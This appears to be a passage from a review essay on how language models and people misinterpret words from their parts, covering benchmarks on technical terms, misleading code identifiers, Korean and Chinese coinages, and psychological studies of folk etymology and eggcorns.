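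| Assumption | Errors on common terms | Errors on rare terms |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 1.0% | 14.0% |
| Only half of rare terms are transparent | 1.0% | 35.0% |
| The parts override one stored meaning in ten | 2.9% | 14.6% |

If the parts of a term sometimes override its stored meaning, errors nearly triple on common terms but barely change on rare ones. Common opaque terms are therefore the best place to look for a shortcut in the full sense. Errors on rare terms could just reflect missing knowledge, which would also fit the models' better results on memorized idioms in MIDAS.

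The evidence is mixed on whether models let a term's parts override a meaning they have already learned. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro usually favoured the stored meaning of a well-known idiom over the literal one, which is the opposite of what guessing from the parts would predict. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test on technical terms, comparing common and rare terms matched for how clearly their parts reveal their meaning.

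### Software engineering terms

*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* is the largest of these studies to test technical definitions directly. The researchers took definitions from an international standard for software vocabulary and made a false version of each. They deleted a phrase from 2,678 definitions and replaced important words in 1,940 with related but wrong ones. For example, they changed a structure of "terms" to a structure of "relation" in the definition of "ontology".

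They then asked five models whether each definition was correct, testing GPT-5.2 with and without its reasoning mode. The table shows how often each model accepted a correct definition and rejected a false one.

| Model | Accepted correct definition | Rejected when a phrase was missing | Rejected when words were swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.6% | 48.4% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.8% | 91.6% | 98.3% |
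| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.2% | 93.9% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 32.9% | 87.2% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2% | 89.6% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 16.3% | 94.4% | 98.7% |

The models rejected 63.0% to 96.2% of false definitions across both kinds. But most models also rejected more than half of the correct definitions, so much of their apparent skill came from a tendency to reject any definition. With correct and false definitions weighted equally, the models were right between 56% and 69% of the time, while random guessing would score 50%.

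The researchers also read samples of the explanations. Most models, when they rejected a correct definition, usually misread it or invented a requirement that it supposedly failed to meet. But 62% of the wrong rejections sampled from GPT-5.2 with reasoning rested on criticism that was accurate but too strict.

Claude Opus 4.6 tended to make the opposite error. The standard defines "demand paging" as moving pages from auxiliary storage to main storage only when a program needs them. When the researchers deleted "to main storage", Opus accepted the definition and restored the missing detail in its own explanation. The information it already had about the term hid the omission. This is almost the reverse of a false decomposition, in which the model lacks a term's meaning and constructs one from the words.

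Some of the "false" definitions are also debatable. One described a "conversational" system as one in which "the interaction resembles a human dialog", but left out that the interaction is between the user and the system. Many experts would probably accept that definition. All six set-ups missed 62 definitions shortened in this way.

We can't tell from this whether any errors came from the words' parts, because the researchers didn't classify errors that way. Also, the prompt as printed has a place for the definition but not for the term it defines. If the models never saw the term, they had no parts to misread and could hardly have known whether a definition was complete, which might explain many of the rejections. To test for false decomposition, researchers would need to give models the terms, ask for definitions, and check whether wrong answers follow from the terms' parts.

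### Misleading names in code

Programs provide a cleaner test, because a programmer can change a name without changing what the program does. Variables and functions often have names that describe their purpose, such as "sort_list". If a researcher renames a sorting function "send_email", it still sorts. A model that describes the function as sending email has relied on its name rather than its code.

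An early paper on this kind of problem, *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023), reported that language models did not recognise when Python identifiers had been swapped, and that larger models did worse.

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, separated the effect of losing a helpful name from the effect of a misleading one. They renamed the identifiers in each program in several ways, including with neutral labels such as "func0" and "var1" and with names taken from an unrelated program. The models then chose between a description of the actual program and a description of the program that had supplied the names.

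| Model | Original names | Neutral names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

Three of the four models did almost as well with neutral names as with the original ones, so they could work out what the program did from the code alone. Misleading names still lowered their accuracy by 20 to 25 points. Relying on names in this way is closer to a shortcut in the full sense than wrongly guessing the meaning of an unknown term, because the models had enough information to answer correctly.

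The effect also appeared when models wrote their own answers. When a program was given names from another program, summaries of it shifted part of the way towards describing that other program. In a code-completion test, misleading names reduced the share of working solutions by 17% to 34% relative to the original names. Changes to the prompt and additional training did not remove the problem.

In another test, Shen and colleagues asked three models to identify the type of a variable, such as a number or a list, when the surrounding code made the answer clear. Changing the variable's name changed accuracy by at most about three points, and none of the differences from the original names was statistically significant. They conclude that names matter less when nearby code makes the answer clear. That seems reasonable, but this test changed one name at a time, while the main tests changed many,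 so a smaller effect is unsurprising.

Newer models still have this problem. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation (2026)* found that Claude Opus 4.6 kept wrong but plausible names when it reconstructed code deliberately made hard to read. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do? (2026)* looks at newer reasoning models and treats misleading names as a source of confident mistakes. Shen and colleagues cite research in which misleading clues in code also gave human programmers a false first impression of what the code did.

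The code experiments are only indirect evidence about how models explain terms. They replaced whole names, so they did not test whether a model combines the parts of a name incorrectly. The model could also read the program, whereas a question such as "What does Shell sort mean?" supplies only the name. If a word in the name is misleading, the model has to correct for it from memory.

### Is composing the mistake?

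When a term wasn't in the model's training data, guessing its meaning from its parts may be the best the model can do. In the worked example, 80% of terms are transparent, so if the model stored transparent and opaque terms at the same rate, such guesses would be right for 80% of the terms it hadn't stored.

Orland's defence of the badger explanation also applies here. The model's mistake is presenting its guess as an established definition, without a warning. Scoring rules that reward guessing make models less likely to give such a warning.

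This seems right for terms the model hasn't learned, but a warning can help only if the model can distinguish definitions it has composed from those it remembers. Otherwise, it will omit the warning where readers most need it. Attaching the warning to every definition would not help either, because readers would learn to ignore it. Researchers could test this by asking models to label definitions of common, rare and invented terms as known or inferred, then comparing the error rates under the two labels.

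The defence doesn't work for errors caused by misleading names in code. Three of the models could identify nearly every program when its names were neutral, so they had enough evidence to answer correctly without guessing from the names. A warning would therefore be a poor remedy for these errors.

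## Correct definitions with wrong accounts of how the word was formed

A correct definition can come with a false account of the word's origin, as in the hamburger example. Of the errors researchers have measured in models, this one is closest to folk etymology in the sense of a false belief about a word's origin.

The best evidence comes from three sets of new words published in 2026, two in Korean and one in Chinese. New words are useful here because experts can often still identify their source words, and researchers can check whether a word appeared before or after a model's training cutoff.

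### Choosing how speakers made a word

For KoAGE, Kim and colleagues collected 4,271 Korean coinages and tested 21 models, 13 of them proprietary. Each word has a year of first known use, so they could score each model separately on words from before and after its cutoff.

The test of formation analysis covered 1,332 entries. For each word, the model chose among five ways of forming words, each shown with a proposed division of the word, or "not decomposable". One Korean coinage, 갑분싸 (*gapbunssa*), refers to the moment when a conversation suddenly turns awkward. It combines the first syllables of *gapjagi* ("suddenly"), *bunwigi* ("mood") and *ssahada* ("to feel chilly").

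| Type | What speakers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compounding | Join whole roots | 폭염거지, "heat-wave pauper" |
| Derivation | Add an affix to a base | 하이볼족, "highball tribe" |
| Blending | Join fragments of two words | 호캉스, a hotel holiday, from "hotel" and French *vacances* |
| Abbreviation | Keep the first syllables of a phrase, or clip a word | 갑분싸 |
| Syntactic fusion | Freeze a grammatical ending inside a word | 없던아빠, "the dad there never was" |

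HyperCLOVA X 003, from the Korean company Naver, defined more older words correctly than GPT-4o did (35.1% against 22.1%), but it chose the right formation type for far fewer of them (22.9% against 51.6%). Its score on formation types was not far above the 17% expected from guessing. HyperCLOVA had no general trouble with multiple choice, since it scored 89.5% when it had to pick the coinage that fitted a gap in a sentence.

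### What a definition adds

To test whether wrong analyses came only from not knowing a word's meaning, Kim and colleagues reran the formation task with correct definitions, reworded to avoid giving away the answer. The proprietary models gained only 3.3 points on average on older words, but 10.8 points on newer words.

The small gain on older words is the net result of larger changes in both directions. With the definition, the models corrected their answers on 12.0% of the older words but switched from a right answer to a wrong one on 8.6%. They were wrong with and without the definition on another 34.2%.

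Kim and colleagues conclude that a model's existing analysis of a familiar word persists even when the model is given the correct definition. The definition added 5.3 points on older words the model could not define, but only 0.2 points on those it had defined correctly. However, a definition gives a model little new information about a word it can already define, so the gain should be near zero even if the model has no fixed analysis of the word. The result better supports the simpler claim that knowing a word's meaning does not by itself correct a wrong analysis of its form.

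They also attach significance to the models doing slightly better on newer words than on older ones when given definitions. That gap of 2.1 points depends heavily on one model, Solar Pro 4, which had only 52 newer words in this task. Without it, the gap is about one point. The difference in how much the definition helped depends less on that model. Without it, the average gain is still 8.8 points on newer words, against 3.3 on older ones.

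The researchers then gave four models the true constituents along with the definition. The table shows accuracy on older words, in percent, and the share of errors the models still made with the definition alone that were corrected when the constituents were added.

| Model | Word only | With definition | With definition and constituents | Remaining errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 sol | 83.0 | 85.7 | 86.6 | 20 |
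| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.0 | 80.9 | 70.6 | 27 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.6 | 80.2 | 83.6 | 31 |
| Solar Pro 4 | 55.1 | 57.8 | 61.2 | 32 |

Giving the models each word's constituents corrected only 20% to 31% of the remaining errors in the first three models, and about the same share in Solar Pro 4. Claude Sonnet 5 did worse overall with the constituents. It corrected some answers but must have changed right answers to wrong ones on about 15% of the words. Perhaps seeing the complete source words made some blends look like compounds.

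When a model identifies a word's parts correctly but mislabels how they were combined, its account of the word's origin may still be right. Kim and colleagues caution that the most persistent errors, about 9% of older words, cluster at two unclear boundaries, where models mistook derivation for compounding and abbreviation for blending. Human annotators disagree about these cases too. Someone who knows that 호캉스 comes from "hotel" and *vacances* knows its origin, whichever label they prefer. Part of the error rate therefore reflects disagreement about linguistic categories rather than folk etymology.

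### Words that lose their parts

Blends and abbreviations are harder to define than compounds because they drop much of the words they are made from, while compounds keep those words whole. The table shows how often the proprietary models gave a fully correct definition of older words.

| Type | From the word alone | With one example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Derivation | 39.4% | 55.5% |
| Noun phrase | 39.3% | 53.4% |
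| Compounding | 36.0% | 51.5% |
| Blending | 28.0% | 50.6% |
| Abbreviation | 23.1% | 41.3% |

When given an example sentence, the models did nearly as well on blends as on compounds, presumably because the sentence supplied information that the blend's form had lost. Inferring meaning from a word's parts also explains some of the models' success with words they probably had not seen. The proprietary models defined 19.5% of the most transparent newer words but only 1.9% of the least transparent ones.

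When given a word's definition and asked how the word was formed, five recent models correctly identified 82% of blends but only 65% of derivations, although derivations were the easiest type to define. Much of this gap could come from the unclear boundary between derivation and compounding.

Shortening a phrase can also make the remaining syllables look like other words. Kim and colleagues report that models misread 내세가불, which shortens a longer phrase, as 내세 ("the next life") plus 가불 ("an advance on wages"). Both are real words, so the division looks convincing. Another error involved 타코트레이드, "TACO trade", whose first word is an acronym for "Trump always chickens out" but looks like the name of the food.

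The same models are better at forming words than these results might suggest. When Kim and colleagues gave single models the source words of about two dozen real coinages, the models combined them by the same method as the original speakers in 82% of cases. The models seem to have learned how Korean speakers shorten and join words. Recovering the source words from a coinage is harder, because many sets of source words could have produced the same syllables.

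### Recovering the source words

The multiple-choice task spares a model most of this work because each option already divides the word into parts. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed the options in *KoNeoBench*. They asked nine models to briefly analyse how speakers had formed each of 396 Korean blends and abbreviations, then name its source words.

The score combines coverage *C*, the share of true source words that the model found, with precision *P*, the share of its proposed words that were right and in the right position:

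F1 = 2*CP* / (*C* + *P*)

For example, 오하운 shortens the words for "today", "day" and "exercise", and means exercising every day. GPT-5.4 replaced "day" with "lower body". It got two of the three words right, so coverage, precision and F1 were all 0.67.

GPT-5.4 had the highest average F1 of the nine models, 50.0 out of 100, and the mean across models was 26.9. In some of its errors, it clearly split a word into the wrong parts. 헬스닥 combines "hell" with Kosdaq, the name of a Korean stock market, but GPT-5.4 derived it from "health" and "doctor". The first two syllables, 헬스, spell the Korean form of "health", which suggests the wrong place to divide the word, as "ham" does in "hamburger".

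GPT-5.4's definitions seemed much better. They averaged 7.49 points out of 10 from the word alone and 8.69 with an example sentence. But up to three points rewarded style, such as brevity and dictionary-like wording, so a score of 7.49 doesn't mean that it defined 75% of the words correctly. The definition test also covered all 1,785 words in the collection, most of them phrases or other types with less deleted material. A fair comparison would score definitions and source words on the same 396 items. Without one, we can't tell how often GPT-5.4 knew what a word meant but derived it from the wrong parts. Its definition of 헬스닥, for example, may have been wrong too.

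People also found it hard to recover the source words. Lee and colleagues gave 50 words to twenty native Korean speakers, half of them linguistics majors. The majors scored 63.4 and the others 50.2, so training in linguistics seems to help. GPT-5.4, the best model, scored 51.0 on the same words, about the same as the speakers who hadn't studied linguistics.

### A correct meaning in place of the source

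Researchers can measure the gap between knowing what a word means and knowing how it was formed by asking a model for both. Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *CNEO-BENCH*, did this for part of a collection of 4,759 Chinese coinages, on which they tested 18 models. Many Chinese internet expressions replace a phrase with characters or numbers that sound similar, such as 886, which sounds roughly like 拜拜咯, "bye-bye". Others split one character into two, so that 彳亍 stands for 行, "okay".

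The models first defined each expression and later had to restore its source form. For the sound-based expressions, they also saw an example sentence. If a model defined *A* + *B* expressions correctly but restored only *A* of them, its failure rate is

*B* / (*A* + *B*).

In the five models that the researchers analysed closely, this rate ranged from 24.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 54.1% for Gemma 3 27B among expressions that replace Chinese characters with similar-sounding ones. Kimi-K2.5, which gave the best definitions, failed to restore 27.9%. The collection has only 29 number puns and 23 split characters, so the rates for those are less reliable.

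The examples in the paper suggest that these errors are not cases of models knowing what an expression means but not where it comes from.

| Expression | Source form | Model's answer when asked for the source |
|---|---|---|
| 石乐志 | 失了智, "lost one's wits" | 失智, "dementia" |
| 河蟹, "river crab" | 和谐, "harmony", an ironic word for censorship | 删除, "delete" |
| 3q | "thank you" | 谢谢, Chinese for "thank you" |
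| 大清药丸 | 大清要完, "the Qing dynasty is finished" | the same phrase with one extra character |

In each of these answers, the model gave a related meaning or came close to the source phrase but missed the exact match that the scoring required. It did not misread any of the terms literally, for example by explaining 河蟹 in terms of crabs.

In nine of the paper's ten examples, the model had stated the source form, or the key part of it, in its definition. Kimi-K2.5 explained that 石乐志 sounds like 失了智, then answered 失智 when asked for the source. It had the information but did not use it in the second task. Zhao and colleagues suggest two causes. Training text may rarely link a coinage to its source form, and models may have had little practice at restoring one. The examples fit the second cause better, though ten chosen cases can't show how common this pattern is.

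Errors other than paraphrase may come closer to false etymology. On the similar-sounding expressions, paraphrases made up only 38.0% of Kimi-K2.5's errors and unrelated phrases made up 32.9%, although Zhao and colleagues call paraphrase the dominant failure. Unrelated phrases made up more than half of Qwen3-32B's errors. Some of these phrases could be invented origins, or could arise because text gives models little direct information about sound, but the published examples don't include them.

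Foreign borrowings produced the reverse pattern. GPT-5.1 picked the right explanation of where the expression came from for 86.4% of the borrowings but correctly defined only 42.5%. A language model had written the wrong explanations to sound like plausible etymologies, and the researchers checked them by hand. Some of the difference comes from the format, since models chose among four explanations and guessing would get a quarter right. The researchers' scoring also rejected some human definitions that gave the right meaning but omitted the source, such as defining 哈基米 as "cat" without mentioning Japanese. The people who wrote those definitions may not have known the source.

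### What the tests miss about origin stories

When a user asks where a word comes from, a model usually answers with a paragraph, which may name the source words, the language, the date, the inventor and the reason for the choice. Any of these can be wrong, and a multiple-choice test of formation types would miss many such errors. "Shell sort" is a compound whether "Shell" is a surname or a reference to layers. Similarly, a model could correctly classify 헬스닥 as a blend but derive it from "health" and "doctor" instead of "hell" and "Kosdaq".

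Kim and colleagues reduced this problem by printing a division of the word with each option. However, the model then only has to recognise the right division, so the test does not show whether it would have produced a false one unprompted. The test also gives no credit for saying that a word's origin is unknown, which is sometimes the correct answer.

*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* found that models sometimes judged a definition correctly for faulty reasons. Every model would have scored lower if its explanation had to be right too. GPT-5.2 rejected 96.1% of false definitions with its reasoning mode on and 96.2% with it off, but its explanations contained fewer mistakes with the mode on, an improvement that scores based only on the final choice did not show.

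There seems to be no good systematic test of whether models give correct origins for English words. *PhantomBench* includes similar questions about a term's linguistic origin, the reason for its name, and its timeline from earliest roots to current use. But the terms are invented, so the questions can only show whether a model makes up a history for a word that has none.

A better test would take English words with well-documented origins, ask a model for each word's definition and origin in separate conversations, and have lexicographers check each claim. It would also need opaque and misleading words such as "hamburger", and some words whose origin is unknown. The important results would be the share of correctly defined words that were given a false origin, and how many of those false origins were based on the word's apparent parts.

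The existing English evidence is mostly anecdotal. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test of whether models repeat false answers learned from human writing, includes a few questions about word origins. *Truth Forest* (2023), which describes a method for making models more truthful, prints some answers to such questions. One question was why "420" refers to marijuana. The unmodified Llama 2-Chat's answer was that the origin was unclear but the term was believed to have started as a code among California high school students in the 1970s. With the method applied, the answer was that it was probably a California police code, which is a popular myth.

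## How human folk etymology compares

People also explain words from the wrong parts, and psychologists have studied this at several stages, from the first fraction of a second of reading a word to the stories people tell about its origin. Their experiments did not include language models, so most of the comparison relies on separate studies of people and models.

### Splitting words without trying

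"Corner" looks like "corn" plus "-er", just as "walker" is "walk" plus "-er", but corners have nothing to do with corn. Rastle, Davis and New (2004), in *The broth in my brother's brothel*, tested whether readers split such words anyway. They used masked priming, in which a first word, the prime, flashes on a screen too briefly for most people to notice. A second word, the target, then appears, and the participant decides whether it is a real English word. If people recognise "corn" faster after "corner" than after an unrelated word, "corner" must have helped them recognise it.

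In *An Examination of Models of Reading Multi-morphemic and Pseudo Multi-morphemic Words*, Lupker and Spinelli (2023) repeated the experiment with 124 students at a Canadian university. They used 36 of the original 50 targets of each kind and showed each prime for 50 milliseconds. Students responded to targets like "corn" in an average of 678 milliseconds after primes like "corner" and 705 after unrelated primes, a gain of 27 milliseconds. The table gives the gains in both experiments.

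| Prime and target | Ending of the prime | Original, 62 people | Repeat, 124 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| walker, walk | Real suffix | 27 ms | 27 ms |
| corner, corn | Looks like a suffix | 22 ms | 27 ms |
| brothel, broth | Not a suffix | 4 ms | 11 ms |

Shared letters can't explain most of the effect, because "brothel" contains "broth" just as "corner" contains "corn". The difference is that "-er" is a familiar English suffix and "-el" is not.

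Two theories that Lupker and Spinelli discuss explain this as competition between words. Seeing "brothel" activates the reader's memory of both "brothel" and "broth", and the longer word then suppresses the shorter one. "Corner" would suppress "corn" in the same way, but the familiar "-er" briefly weakens the suppression. In one version of the theory, this happens because "corn" and "-er" together account for every letter. The made-up word "brothap" does speed up recognition of "broth", which fits the idea, since the reader has no stored word "brothap" to suppress it.

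Other researchers think the effect comes from meaning. Some of the supposedly unrelated pairs are connected, such as "archer" and "arch" or "fruitless" and "fruit". The same pattern appeared in a later experiment that controlled for this, but in several others false suffixes helped less than real ones, and sometimes hardly at all. Lupker and Spinelli also found a clear difference between real and false suffixes using a more sensitive method, in which the target itself flashes up before the prime. They still think readers probably split both kinds of word.

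Whatever its cause, the false split doesn't last. Lupker and Spinelli cite an earlier experiment in which "corner" stopped speeding up responses to "corn" once people saw "corner" long enough to notice it. Nobody concludes from the split that a corner is a place for corn. Automatic splitting can make the wrong parts available, but a folk etymology arises only if someone uses those parts to explain the word.

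### Children's reasons for names

*The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (Berko, 1958) is best known for asking children to form the plural of the made-up word "wug". Berko also asked the children, who were between four and seven, to explain some compounds they already used, such as why a blackboard is called a blackboard.

Some children repeated the name, saying that a blackboard is called a blackboard because it is a blackboard. Such answers made up 23% of the younger children's answers and 9% of the older children's. Most answers named a striking feature of the object, such as that you write on it. Only 13% were etymological in Berko's sense, meaning that they took account of both parts of the word.

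A thing's most noticeable feature sometimes appears in its name, so a child who mentions that feature can seem to be explaining the word's origin. For "fireplace", 72% of the answers were that you put fire in it. But 67% of the children who explained "Thanksgiving" said that you eat lots of turkey, although adults explicitly teach children where that name comes from. For "birthday", only 2% mentioned that it was a day, and many talked about presents or cake. The children who explained "fireplace" well may therefore have mentioned fire because it is the most noticeable thing about a fireplace, without analysing the word.

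Transparent words such as "fireplace" are a poor test of whether a model can work out a word's origin, because a model that explains "fireplace" correctly may only be describing what a fireplace is.

Some of the children did analyse the words, but wrongly. One thought an airplane was a "plain thing that goes in the air", and another thought that people eat breakfast fast because they are rushing to school. A third said that you hold a handkerchief in your hand and go "kerchoo". One adult in the study, a college graduate, explained "handkerchief" the same way.

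Berko thought people can attach any meaning they like to the parts of a compound as long as they use the whole word correctly. This helps explain why mistaken beliefs about a word's parts survive. A child who thinks "breakfast" refers to eating fast will still ask for breakfast at the right time, so nobody has a reason to correct the mistake. Similarly, a model can define a word correctly for thousands of users without anyone discovering that it would get the origin wrong.

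Berko also suggested that children look for meaning in names because some, like "merry-go-round", fit so well that children come to expect other compounds to make sense too. Coil and Shwartz's point about noun compounds suggests a similar explanation for models, since deriving a compound's meaning from its parts usually works.

### Words that learners think they know

Children usually know what a word means and are wrong only about why the thing is called that. Adults reading in a foreign language can get the meaning wrong too. Laufer (2012), in *The lexical plight in second language reading*, distinguishes words that readers don't know from words they only think they know. One cause of such false confidence is what Laufer calls deceptive transparency, in which a word seems to consist of meaningful parts but its meaning is not the sum of them. Learners have taken "outline" to mean "out of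 line", "nevertheless" to mean "never less" and "discourse" to mean "without direction".

This is probably the closest human equivalent of a model's false gloss of a real technical term. The learner knows "out" and "line", combines them sensibly and gets a meaning that may fit the sentence, so they see no reason to open a dictionary. But examples like these don't show how often learners make such mistakes, so we can't use them to judge whether models make them more or less often.

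The meaning of a similar-sounding word can also mislead people who are learning a new one, according to research cited by Sommer and Floyd, whose own experiments appear below. The learners did not seem to be aware of this influence, so at least some of these errors do not come from deliberately trying to explain the word.

Most studies of idioms use multiple-choice questions, and the answers are hard to compare with a paragraph from a chatbot. The answers in *High ceilings and ingenuine allies* are easier to compare, because native English speakers and German-speaking learners described the meanings of 100 difficult idioms in their own words. Researchers could give the same idioms to a model and compare the wrong descriptions. They would need new ratings of how transparent each idiom is, though, because the study's ratings came from an OpenAI model, and the comparison should partly test how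 models rate transparency.

### When the wrong meaning seems natural

A meaning can also seem obvious just because someone has learned it. In 1995 the psychologists Boaz Keysar and Bridget Bly published experiments on old idioms that their participants didn't know. "The goose hangs high", for example, once meant that things were going well. Some participants read it in a story that supported this meaning, and others in a story that supported the opposite.

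The participants then judged how someone who had never learned the idiom would understand it. They tended to expect that person to choose the meaning they themselves had learned, even when it was false. Either meaning could come to seem right, because a goose hanging from a beam could suggest a well-stocked kitchen or simply a dead animal.

The feeling that an idiom's words lead naturally to its meaning is poor evidence that they do, because people can find the link after they learn the meaning and then believe it was there all along. The transparency ratings in MIDAS may have the same problem. Researchers could adapt Keysar and Bly's design to test models' explanations directly.

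A model's explanation may mislead readers in the same way. Someone who reads that the badger saying means you can't fool a person twice will probably find that the words fit. They may take this as confirmation, although a different explanation might have seemed just as convincing.

### False origins as memory aids

Sommer and Floyd, in *The functional view of intuitive etymological explanations* (2025), propose that invented word origins, which linguists have mostly treated as a nuisance, help people remember a large vocabulary. For example, one child supposed that coffee got its name because it makes you cough. With that explanation, the word's sound no longer seems arbitrary.

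Two experiments tested this with 30 uncommon English words, such as "barracking", which means loud vocal criticism. In the first, 60 adults learned some of the words with an origin story and others with an example sentence. Half made up the stories and sentences themselves, and the other half read existing ones, such as the false story that "barracking" comes from the way soldiers talk in their barracks. In the second, another 60 adults learned 28 of the words, some with a false origin and some with the true one.

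Everyone then took two tests. In one, they saw a reworded definition and had to type the word it described. In the other, they had to choose a word from a list of all the words to fill a gap in a sentence. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

| Comparison | People | Definition test | Sentence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own origin story against own example sentence | 30 | 46% against 32% | 49% against 46% |
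| Existing false origin against existing example sentence | 30 | 47% against 41% | 55% against 54% |
| Existing false origin against true origin | 60 | 38% against 32% | 47% against 44% |

On the definition test, the first and third differences were statistically significant and the second was borderline. No difference on the sentence test was significant. When Sommer and Floyd combined the two tests, false or invented origins had a small but significant advantage in both experiments.

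They first suspected that practice with example sentences had helped people on the sentence test and hidden the benefit of the stories. But the second experiment had no example sentences and produced the same pattern, so the reason remains unclear.

The largest difference, 46% against 32%, comes from only 30 people. The number of people in the second experiment is also slightly uncertain, because the statistics imply a count of 57, but Sommer and Floyd mention excluding only one of the 60. They describe their results as a first step and plan to repeat the experiments with more people.

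The benefit may come from the familiar words in the false stories rather than from the stories being false. One of the words was "weever", a fish with poisonous spines. The false story was that weevers "weave their way close to shore", while the true origin was an Old French word, *wivre*, for a serpent or dragon. "Weave" is familiar and sounds like "weever", so it helps people remember what to type. *Wivre* helps much less if they don't know Old French. A true origin based on familiar English words might work just as well, but the researchers deliberately chose words whose popular origins differed from the real ones.

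Because all participants also saw the correct definition, the experiments suggest only that a false origin can help someone remember a word's real meaning, not that a false meaning is useful. The story that the first hamburgers contained ham is fairly harmless because it is wrong only about the word's origin. A story about nested layers might help a student remember the name "Shell sort", but it would also give them the wrong idea of how the method works.

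People who read existing stories remembered the words about as well as people who made up their own, so an origin story from a chatbot might also help its reader remember a word. Nobody seems to have tested this. The model gains no lasting memory from telling the story, because an ordinary conversation does not change its weights. The story can influence later answers in the same conversation, but not in a new one unless the system saves it.

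### What prompts a guess and which parts it uses

Human folk etymology usually affects words that contain something unfamiliar, such as a foreign word or an old word no longer in use. English speakers turned Spanish *cucaracha* into "cockroach" and, in some dialects, asparagus into "sparrowgrass". Models seem most at risk in a similar situation, when an expression is unfamiliar but its parts are familiar, as with "dimicillin".

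People can start wondering about a word unprompted, whereas a chatbot normally explains one only when someone asks about it or the explanation fits the answer it is writing. The experiments don't show how often people make up origins in everyday life, because Berko asked the children for reasons and Sommer and Floyd told participants to invent stories. If the etymologies people invent in such experiments are partly a response to the instructions, so is a model's answer to "Where does this word come from?"

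People also rely on sound. The child who explained "airplane" heard "plain" in it, and another connected "Friday" with fried fish. A text-based model receives tokens instead of sounds and has to learn from text that "plane" and "plain" sound alike. So if models work out false origins for themselves, they should make fewer mistakes based on sound than people, and more based on spelling. Researchers could test this with words whose sound suggests one false part and whose spelling suggests another.

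Tokenizers divide words quite differently from people. Readers seem to split "corner" because "-er" is a familiar suffix, whereas a tokenizer may split "hothead" into ho·the·a·d because of how often letters occur together. The parts in models' explanations look much more like the ones people use. GPT-5.4 derived 헬스닥 from "health" and "doctor", and Google's summary interpreted "fish" as a golf ball. In these cases the explanation used whole words or familiar fragments, whatever tokens the model received.

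In people, automatic splitting and folk etymology follow slightly different rules. Seeing "brothel" barely speeds up recognition of "broth", apparently because "-el" is left over. But English speakers found "ham" in "hamburger" before "burger" meant anything on its own, and "kerchoo" is only roughly like "kerchief". A person explaining a word can ignore a leftover piece or change it to fit. This is a reason not to treat the priming results as a direct explanation of folk etymology, let alone of similar mistakes in models.

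### Doubt

Models' explanations of fictitious drugs often included no warning that they were guesses. None of these human experiments measured how often people guess without saying so. Many of Berko's younger children gave no answer, perhaps because they realised they didn't know or just because they found the question odd. Sommer and Floyd asked people to make something up, so the participants had no reason to add that they were unsure.

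The results from Keysar and Bly suggest that people, like models, may not reliably notice when they are inventing an explanation. Their participants mistook something they had learned for something anyone could work out. A fair test would be to ask people and models about the same mix of real and invented words, let both say they don't know, and count how often each gives a warning with a wrong answer.

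### Eggcorns and the spread of mistakes

Most private explanations of words stay hidden, but some show up in spelling. In 2003 the linguist Mark Liberman wrote about a woman who used "egg corn" for "acorn", and his colleague Geoffrey Pullum suggested calling such changes eggcorns. An eggcorn replaces part of an expression with a similar-sounding word that seems to make sense. Other examples are "damp squid" for "damp squib" and "old-timers' disease" for "Alzheimer's disease".

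An eggcorn shows how a person has understood a phrase, so a researcher does not need to ask, but it is much weaker evidence about a model. A model that writes "damp squid" for "damp squib" has not misheard anything, and it may have learned the phrase from the many people who write it that way.

An eggcorn may be used by only one person. If enough people adopt it, it becomes folk etymology in the sense of a change to the word itself. This happened to "hangnail", which came from Old English words for "painful" and "nail" and once meant a corn on the foot. People changed the first part to "hang", and the word later came to mean a loose piece of skin beside a fingernail.

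A false analysis can have other effects even when it doesn't change the word. In 2007 Turkey's Democrat Party put a white horse on its logo because many voters understood *Demokrat* as *demir kırat*, "iron white horse".

Human folk etymologies spread as people repeat them. A chatbot can give similar explanations to many people who have never spoken to each other. Some of them may publish what they read, which could put the mistake into the training text of later models. Models have already picked up "vegetative electron microscopy" and bixonimania from published text, but no model invented either. There seems to be no documented case of people widely adopting a false etymology that a model invented.

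### Copied or invented

When a model gives a false word origin, it may be repeating a human folk etymology that it learned. The serviceberry, for instance, gets its name from Latin *sorbus* through Old English *syrfe*. A popular story connects the name with church services, because the tree blossoms in spring, when travelling preachers could start their rounds again. In another version, the services were funerals for people who had died during the winter.

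If a model's explanation includes the story about the preachers, the model probably retrieved it. The parts "service" and "berry" might suggest a link to church, but they would hardly suggest travelling preachers and the end of winter. The sore eyelids in the chatbots' descriptions of bixonimania pointed to retrieval in the same way.

Matching details are good evidence of copying only when they are unusual. The child and the college graduate in Berko's study both connected "handkerchief" with sneezing, perhaps independently. Two models that give the same simple explanation may also have produced it independently, because the parts make it the obvious guess.

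Researchers can also search a model's training text if it is public, as it is for the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models. If a false origin that OLMo gives appears in that text, OLMo probably copied it, though the match would not prove that the model relied on that passage. Not finding the origin would be weaker evidence that OLMo invented it, since the same story might appear in different words or another language.

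New and invented words offer a cleaner test of whether a model made up an origin story or copied it. If a word first appeared after a model's training cutoff and the model can't search the web, it can't have copied a story that people told about that word. *PhantomBench* uses invented terms and *KoAGE* records when each word came into use, so both can be used for this test. A model could still borrow a story about a similar word, as models did when they gave fictitious drugs the properties of real ones.

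For older words, researchers could change one part of the word and see how the model's explanation changes. Suppose a model explains "serviceberry" with the story about preachers, and is then asked about a made-up tree called the "marketberry". If it answers that the tree blossoms when the spring markets open, it has adapted a learned story to new parts. If it answers that the name is unfamiliar, the first explanation was probably memorized and tied to the exact word. A single word would not be conclusive either way, but a pattern across many words would be informative.

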